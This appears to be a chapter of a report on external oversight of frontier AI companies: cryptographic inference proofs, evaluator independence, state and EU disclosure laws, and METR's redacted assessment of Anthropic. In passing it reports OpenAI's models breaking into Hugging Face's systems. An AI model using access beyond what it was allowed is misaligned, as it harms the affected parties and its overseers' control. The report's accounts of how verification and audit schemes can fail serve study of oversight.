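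Written questions are the easiest of these methods for a company to accept, because it chooses every word the evaluator reads. They also require the most trust. The former OpenAI directors complained of inaccurate answers about safety processes even though they had a legal right to the truth, and an outside evaluator usually has only a contract. Interviewing staff and checking internal records can expose a false answer, but both require much deeper access.

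### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography could in principle let outsiders check some things instead of taking the company's word for them. The most developed attempt from an AI company is FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced on November 2. It addresses the problem that someone who uses an AI model over the internet can't tell whether the answer came from the model the company named. A middleman might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text on its way.

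FlashProve relies on a *zkSNARK*, a short mathematical proof that a calculation was done correctly, which can keep some of the numbers in the calculation secret. It works in three steps:

1. The company publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. It can't change the weights later without the fingerprint ceasing to match.
2. When the model answers a question, the company also produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to that question, give that answer.
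3. Anyone with the fingerprint can check the proof without seeing the weights.

An overseer would mainly use these proofs to check that the model a company tested, or let others test, is the one it later sells. A company that gave testers a well-behaved version and customers a different one could not produce matching proofs for both. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies obey future limits on the pace of AI development.

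A proof of this kind shows only that an answer came from the model the company committed to. That model may still be dangerous, and the proof doesn't show how the company trained it or cover models the company never committed to. It may also expose information a competitor would like to have, since many such systems hide the weights but not the architecture, which OpenAI had kept out of its GPT-4 report. The person checking must trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but doesn't have to trust the company to be honest about the answer.

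Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the computing overhead of a proof at 70 to 95 times the calculation itself. (MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a common design that uses only part of the model for each word.) That is a big improvement, since proofs of this type have typically taken at least 1,000 times as much computing as the calculation, and one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove an answer from a fairly small model. Still, no company will multiply its computing bill by 70 for every customer.

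A company might not have to prove every answer, because an auditor could send questions that look like any customer's and then demand proofs for a random few of the answers. Suppose a company secretly uses a different model for 5% of its answers. If an auditor picks *k* answers at random, the chance that at least one came from the wrong model is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is about 95% for 60 answers. Proving 60 answers takes as much computing as producing 4,200 to 5,700 ordinary ones. For a company that gives a million answers a day, that adds roughly half a percent to one day's computing.

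Rare cheating takes much more computing to catch. If the company switches models for only one answer in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 proofs for the same 95% chance of catching it, and the added computing rises to between 21% and 29% of the day's computing. The method also fails if the company can tell which questions come from the auditor.

Researchers have used similar proofs to show that a model with secret weights achieved a certain test score. By FlashProve's figures, proving the results of a 1,000-question test would cost as much as generating 70,000 to 95,000 ordinary answers, which a large company could easily afford. The company would still have to run the model on the questions, so the evaluator would need a fresh set each time.

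*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how parties that distrust each other could check how AI chips are being used. Devices on the network record its traffic, the operator commits to the records, and inspectors examine a random sample on computers with no outside connection. MIRI does not yet rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which include FlashProve's, but keeps them as a second choice in case they mature.

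### GovAI's seven questions

By September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, though on considerably different terms. That month Charnock and colleagues published their paper on such assessments through GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. Casper, who had argued against relying on questions alone, is one of its eight authors. The paper divides the design of an assessment into seven questions.

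| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what the agents can do; whether models have the aims their developer intended | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Using the systems, talking to staff, reading documents | All three, with a reason for every refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, as long as the work takes, or continuously | Continuously |
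| When do they come? | When the company likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If they can't stay continuously, on a schedule and after serious events |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
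| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A senior employee, then the board, with the government added as the practice matures |

The paper's central claim is that work on site allows deeper access under tighter security. That holds if an evaluator needs to see training code or a live monitoring system, because seeing it in a supervised room is safer than sending passwords over the internet. But companies today mostly give evaluators a finished model behind an API, and bringing them into the building reveals many more secrets than that does. A company that hosts evaluators therefore accepts more exposure in return for better oversight, even if it takes every precaution in the paper.

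The trade-off is sharper when evaluators stay inside a company. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and permanent staff inside the largest banks. Evaluators who stay can follow up on problems and check whether repairs worked, which is valuable when an AI company changes its internal systems every few weeks. But they also learn the company's plans as they develop, and may befriend the people they are assessing. One proposal is to have outside colleagues review the findings, or to rotate the evaluators. Rotation would make friendships less likely, but it would also let more people learn the company's secrets.

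The paper considers an "exit clause" that would let a company block publication of a report and disclose only that the assessment took place, when, and why. This would make companies more willing to take part, but it would also let them hide the worst findings, and the paper ultimately recommends a guarantee that companies can't stop publication. It would allow narrow redactions and have evaluators state whether any affected the conclusions.

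### Who counts as independent

Companies will share sensitive material more readily if they are sure who the evaluators work for, and the public needs the same assurance. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard for this, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It sets the minimum independence, access and openness that an evaluation should have before anyone calls it independent.

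In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is too weak. He imagines a man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's rules would not stop this.

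He objects that the check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These gaps matter for secrecy as well as honesty, because a job offer could come from a competitor. A cooling-off period and a duty to report any offer at once would help. Banning everyone with past ties to an AI company would go too far. Charnock and colleagues note that few people have the necessary skills and that many of them have worked at such a company.

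Bak-Coleman also points out that evaluators may soften a report because they hope to be invited back. A standard for evaluators can do little about that as long as the company decides whom to invite.

AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose whether a competitor of the assessed company owns part of the evaluator but, on his reading, does not expressly forbid the competitor to control it. A company would be unlikely to admit such an evaluator knowingly. The AI Evaluator Forum's separate open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, is stricter. It would bar AI companies from owning or governing the organisations that work inside them, and from making payment depend on the findings. It also calls for companies to host several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements.

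## What the laws and public commitments of 2025 and 2026 let companies keep back

Evaluators who work by invitation see what the company agrees to show them. Three American states have now passed laws that make some of this disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and its main duties begin in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the Illinois law as a significant step beyond the other two because it requires annual audits.

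All three laws apply to developers of *frontier models*, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### What companies must publish and may remove

California requires large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the dangers of a company's own use of its models. The developer also publishes a transparency report with each new model. Much of the report is harmless information, such as the languages the model supports, but large developers must also summarize their risk assessments,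 the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

New York's frameworks and reports are almost identical to California's, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. But California requires a company to say how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Illinois uses California's wording. None of the three states makes a company publish its training methods or the amount of computing it used.

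The redaction rule has nearly the same wording in all three laws. A company may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years.

In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Most competitively sensitive information would qualify. The duty to explain is useful but easy to satisfy. Anthropic's one-line labels on its sabotage risk report would probably have satisfied it, including the one that METR thought was inaccurate.

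A bigger gap is that companies have to explain what they black out, but not what they leave out of a summary. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Leaving out a failed safety test might well break that rule, unless the company could show that it acted in good faith, but leaving out the training method behind the failure probably wouldn't.

### Who can see the originals

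Neither California nor New York gives officials an express right to read the unredacted documents. The five-year rule would mainly matter in a lawsuit, where the attorney general could demand the documents as evidence.

An early version of New York's bill, on the New York State Senate's website, would have gone further by giving the attorney general access to a company's unredacted safety protocol on request. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits that clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it also omits the outside audit in earlier drafts. The act still lets the office that enforces it add reporting requirements by regulation, possibly including a requirement that companies send the office their frameworks.

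Officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The redaction rule covers only documents that a company publishes, so it doesn't extend to these filings. But an incident report needs little more than a date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

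A rival could not get these filings through a public records request, because all three states exempt them. But New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error. It protects risk assessments filed under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. A rival could try to exploit the error but would probably fail, because New York's general public records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and business information whose release would cause substantial competitive harm.

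The states will also publish annual reports on incidents that leave out company names and trade secrets. Only a few companies are large enough to be likely sources, so competitors may be able to guess which one had an incident.

### The Illinois audits

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the rules on frameworks, reports and redactions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

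Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. To protect its secrets, the company may then:

- make the auditor read the material on its premises;
- restrict note-taking and copying;
- forbid the auditor to keep or remove anything;
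- impose confidentiality requirements.

This resembles the clean rooms that companies use before a merger.

Companies and auditors will probably argue about what access is reasonably necessary. The auditor has to decide whether the company does what its framework promises, not whether its models are safe. If a framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor needs the test records, and perhaps the messages about a skipped test. If the framework promises only to "consider appropriate testing", the auditor has much less reason to ask for anything, so the access rule rewards companies for writing vague frameworks.

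The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and explain what kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Officials can also ask the company for access to the report, but the act grants that access "with redactions", so the request may gain them little. As the act stands, a private auditor will know more about a company's compliance than the state that ordered the audit. Another clause exempts from public records requests "any unredacted version" of the report that officials possess. The drafters seem to have expected officials to hold one sometimes, but the act gives them no clear right to it.

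The act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But it sets no cooling-off period, lets one firm audit several rivals, and doesn't forbid a competitor from owning part of the auditor. The report must disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest.

The Illinois General Assembly banned any contract, including a confidentiality agreement, that prevents a company's employees who handle critical safety incidents from telling officials about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Auditors are probably not "covered employees" under the law, so an auditor who found something alarming outside the scope of the audit might be bound to keep quiet about it.

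A company that refuses an audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Companies will probably comply more to avoid bad publicity than to avoid the penalty.

### The European Union

The EU gives its regulator more than any of the three states does. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the model's design, its training process and the computing power used. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue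 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act, including appointed experts, to keep the information they obtain confidential and to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A rival could request documents under the EU's general public-access rules, but the Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

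The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the act's requirements in more detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted safety framework for their most capable models and a report on each of these models, redacted only where national security laws require it. They publish summaries if that is necessary to deal with the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them.

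The Code also requires outside evaluators for these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must have suitable security and agree to protect any confidential business information they need to see.

The company passes the evaluators' reports on to the AI Office as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company could therefore write a confidentiality agreement that kept an awkward report from the regulator, even though it is not allowed to redact its own report for commercial reasons. The AI Office could use its legal powers to request the evaluation results, but it would have to know or suspect that they existed.

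### Washington's unpublished framework

In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to share safety test results with the government. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order creating a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The government can get access to the models up to 30 days before release. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement but has resulted in a licensing system in practice.

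Companies have reason to doubt that the review is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most powerful models, and Anthropic spent about two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A company in that position can't easily refuse a request for information by saying that a competitor might learn it.

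Federal law gives company secrets strong protection. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation commit a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information. But the administration has also kept its own rules for the reviews secret. In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish them. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that parts of the framework may need to stay confidential, but argues that the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

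As the letter rightly points out, if the government shares the framework only with the largest companies, smaller developers won't know what tests their models will face or how long the tests will take, but their biggest rivals will. Secrecy would be defensible if it protected each company's models from the others, but publishing the list of tests without the exact questions would reveal nothing about how any company trains its models.

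OpenAI had welcomed the June order, saying that safety frameworks should draw on "broad stakeholder input", Newsday reported. The 28 organisations would have been willing to give such input.

### The Accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

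The Accord is voluntary, though its supporters call it "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. None of the four is a rule on confidentiality, so each company and its auditor will presumably settle by contract what the auditor may see, what the company may redact, and whether anyone outside the company reads the result. Anthropic and OpenAI could start from their existing agreements with outside evaluators.

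The timetable makes this more likely. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies have until December 31, 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so companies will sign contracts with their auditors before anyone has settled the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. If the standards require information that a contract lets the company withhold, the auditor will have to renegotiate from a weak position.

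An Accord audit would not automatically replace the audit Illinois requires. Illinois lets companies comply through federal rules only if those rules require audits at least roughly as strict as its own. It would be hard for a voluntary promise with no public terms to meet that standard.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a more permanent arrangement. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, funded by the industry and supervised by a government agency. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling a model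 in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

Most of the board's members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would also sit on it.

Hassabis has particular reason to worry about the industry seats, because the host of DeepMind's first safety board was helping to plan a competitor at the time. A board member from OpenAI who heard that Google had submitted a model would know a release was probably less than a month away. If the board also received the test results, the member would learn how good the model was. OpenAI could then bring forward a launch or cut its prices.

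Giving seats to only some companies would worry the others, but giving every company a seat would make the board unwieldy. If the Accord's six signatories each had a seat, along with one each for government and open-source developers, the board would need at least nine other members to keep an independent majority, making 17 in all.

Independent experts are also harder to find than the proposal suggests. For example, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, spent about 12 years at Meta and then started an AI company. He may be an excellent judge of a model, but Google would be unlikely to want him to see its next one.

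The best answer is to give the board no access to the models. It could set the standards, approve the budget and hire the director. Permanent staff under a cooling-off rule would run the tests and report individual results only to the developer and the government. Industry members could then argue about what to test without learning how a rival had done. This would be harder if the staff found something bad enough to justify a slowdown. The industry members would then need to leave the room, because the board would be deciding on the basis of a competitor's secret results.

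Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a government agency like the one that regulates aviation. Such an agency would not need to give companies seats, but it would still have trouble finding experts without ties to them.

### One number under each set of rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and wants to keep that total secret. If each of its chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the training would take 100,000 chips 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

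A rival would like to know how much computing a company used to train a new model. If the model beats the rival's own with the same amount of computing, the company must have found better methods or data. If it used ten times as much, the rival may be able to catch up by buying more chips. Overseers want the number too, partly because it determines whether the laws apply.

| Rules | What officials learn | What an outside evaluator or auditor learns | What rivals and the public learn |
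|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10²⁶ | Whatever the company chooses | More than 10²⁶ |
| New York | More than 10²⁶, or the exact number if the office asks for it | Whatever the company chooses | More than 10²⁶ |
| Illinois, from 2028 | More than 10²⁶, or the exact number if the agency asks for it | Probably the exact number | More than 10²⁶ |
| European Union | The exact number, on request | The exact number, if the job requires it | Usually only that it is above 10²⁵ |
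| Federal access framework | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing |
| The Accord | Unknown | Depends on the contract | Nothing |
| Hassabis's proposed body | Not needed for the tests | Not needed for the tests | Nothing |

A company that publishes the report state laws require for a frontier model also discloses, as a side effect, that it used more than 10²⁶ operations. The company's chips in this example would take about 12 days to do that much computing, so a rival still can't tell whether the training run lasted two weeks or four months.

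New York and Illinois could learn more through the disclosure statements that large developers must file, which must contain whatever information the state requires. New York's special exemption from public records requests does not mention these statements. If the office asked for the number in a statement, the company would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets to keep it from the public.

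In Illinois, the auditor has a good argument for seeing the exact computing figure, since it shows which of the company's models the act covers. If the figure appeared in the audit report, the company could black it out but would have to say that it had removed a computing figure as a trade secret. Readers would then know that someone outside the company had checked it.

The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses that threshold. The Commission publishes a list of these models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but keeps the underlying figures confidential.

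California's definition of a covered model depends on a number that the law lets the developer keep secret, so outsiders currently mostly can't verify whether a model is covered. The state's legislators seem to have noticed this weakness. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definition, and it must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

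## Anthropic and METR in 2026: wide access, redacted evidence

In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily showed METR its computing figures and unreleased results, though no American law yet in force makes an AI company show these to outsiders. The two organisations had worked up to this for about a year through METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

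### The earlier reviews

METR (2025) reviewed a pilot version of these reports in October 2025. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on this evidence, so readers could see roughly which parts of the review they had to take on trust.

A review from May 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used AI, that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests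 and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. Six months later, METR published an assessment devoted to that possibility.

METR published two versions of the May review. The first covered the Risk Report as METR originally received it, and the second covered the changes Anthropic planned to make in response. METR told readers to rely on the first. Julian Huppert, who chaired DeepMind's health panel, had complained that journalists assumed companies cleaned up critical reports before release. Publishing both versions lets readers see what the company changed.

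Readers still could not check much of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material that Anthropic used but did not publish: internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

METR made larger concessions to get four companies to take part in a joint assessment that spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions a "silent exit option" that let a company drop out without the public hearing about it. METR contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with the main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer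 standards for what the evaluator and the public can see.

### What METR asks for

On October 14, 2026, METR published its policy on transparency in risk assessments. Under it, a company may have a *redaction right*, the contractual right to remove passages from an overseer's report before publication. But METR must be free to disclose whether the company used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Such a disclosure is a *statement of limits*, an evaluator's public account of what it was refused or had to remove and how that affects its conclusions.

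A made-up example shows why the second part matters. Suppose an evaluator has seven pieces of alarming evidence and three reassuring ones, and the company removes six of the alarming ones as trade secrets. Readers see one alarming piece and three reassuring ones, so an alarming conclusion looks unfounded, and the evaluator may be tempted to soften it. If the evaluator can tell readers that the conclusion rests on the six missing pieces, it has less reason to soften the conclusion, and readers know not to judge it by the remaining four.

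Readers can't tell from the disclosure whether the evaluator interpreted the missing evidence correctly. To check, they would need the evidence or a second evaluator who had seen it.

### The terms of October 15

On October 15 Anthropic announced the terms on which outside evaluators would work inside the company, as Dario Amodei had promised in September. Six METR staff would get *employee-like access*, meaning access to internal tools, documents and staff close to that of the company's own researchers, in this case Anthropic's risk team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company supplied equipment and a workspace in its offices.

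Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept the right to require narrow redactions. These terms were clearly better than those for METR's review of the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, under which Anthropic could have blocked the review entirely. That review came out five days later, but METR had agreed to it earlier. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and expected different terms in future.

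Anthropic said it did not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

The company also said it was working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had broken into in July. The other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Some difference in access makes sense, since an evaluator who only tests whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't need to see the company's computing budget. The tighter limits on publishing are harder to explain, because evaluators with less access have fewer secrets they could reveal.

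Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would reduce the need for trust, because another group could run them and compare the results. METR's main assignment at Anthropic was not a repeatable test.

### Are the evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compared METR's staff with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges had already criticized this comparison in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules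 for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

The shared building is a risk to secrecy as well as independence. An evaluator who works with Anthropic's training data during the day and eats dinner near a competitor's researchers has to be careful every evening not to reveal what they saw.

Gyges's strongest point is that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority, so limits on what it can publish weaken it much more. American bank examiners publish almost nothing about individual banks, but they don't need to, because their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Its influence depends on persuading the public, governments and Anthropic's own staff, and a redaction can remove the evidence it would use.

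Gyges goes too far in calling the arrangement so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. An overseer without legal power can still publish things a company dislikes, as METR did in May and again in November.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on August 12, nine weeks before the public announcement, and finished on October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

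Anthropic showed METR unusually sensitive material. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR lists:

- measurements from *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and from *reinforcement learning*, in which it gets rewards for doing tasks well;
- the computing power used for training in each area;
- benchmark scores for internal models;
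- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work;
- forecasts of how a future model would perform.

A competitor would want all of this. The division of computing power would show which kind of training Anthropic thought was worth paying for, and the forecasts would show how good a model the competitor would soon have to beat.

METR called the access unprecedented, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's records and what its staff said, so METR's conclusions depend on Anthropic having recorded the scores honestly and correctly.

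### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the rate had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

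Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified this finding, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, which may matter a good deal because much research is not well specified. An AI that can carry out any experiment may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth doing.

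The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR's main estimate is that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on choices that the interval leaves out:

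- *The scale.* Benchmarks don't come with a natural unit of difficulty. If the gap between hard and very hard tasks is larger than the index assumes, recent progress has been faster than it looks. Under different assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.
- *The starting period.* Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. In the invented example, if its normal pace was really 12 points a year, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.
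- *The choice of models.* When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace. Scores from unreleased models make that much harder to believe. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Anthropic let METR publish information here that outsiders could not have found on their own.

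### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the overall speedup was only 1.3 times, the same share would mean that AI was making progress about 1.2 times as fast.

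The interviews gave METR some idea of what caused the speedup, though Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. In one interview that Brinsa describes, a researcher recalled that some experiments were never run because each took a day or two to set up. With AI's help, staff now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute.

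In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is right, the company as a whole could be only about twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50).

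In that example, further improvements in AI would help very little. Even if the 55% took no time, the other 45% would remain, limiting Anthropic to about 2.2 times its old pace. Readers therefore need to know the bottlenecks to judge whether progress will keep accelerating. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

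### Which conclusions a reader can check

The assessment came out on November 5. METR could share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR used its new right to say so. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant point in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

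The conclusions differ a great deal in how much of their support is public.

| Conclusion | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast as before | The method and the alternative estimates | Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models |
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The index results | The unpublished evidence METR also considered |
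| Growth in training compute does not explain the speedup | Very little | Anthropic's computing figures and METR's reading of them |
| AI causes most of the speedup | Some staff comments and informal polls | METR's choice between competing explanations |
| Nothing yet seen would stop further acceleration | Very little | The redacted analysis of bottlenecks |

Readers can examine the evidence about what has happened much more closely than the evidence about why it happened or whether it will continue. Governments deciding whether to slow AI development would care most about whether it will continue.

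Brinsa reports that METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic has not disputed this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted the same point a month later in a letter to a British parliamentary committee, calling it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" (White, 2026).

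Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. This is plausible, since METR found the hidden evidence more informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it all together. This suggests that the redactions don't hide a single decisive graph, and that sensible people could read the full report and still disagree.

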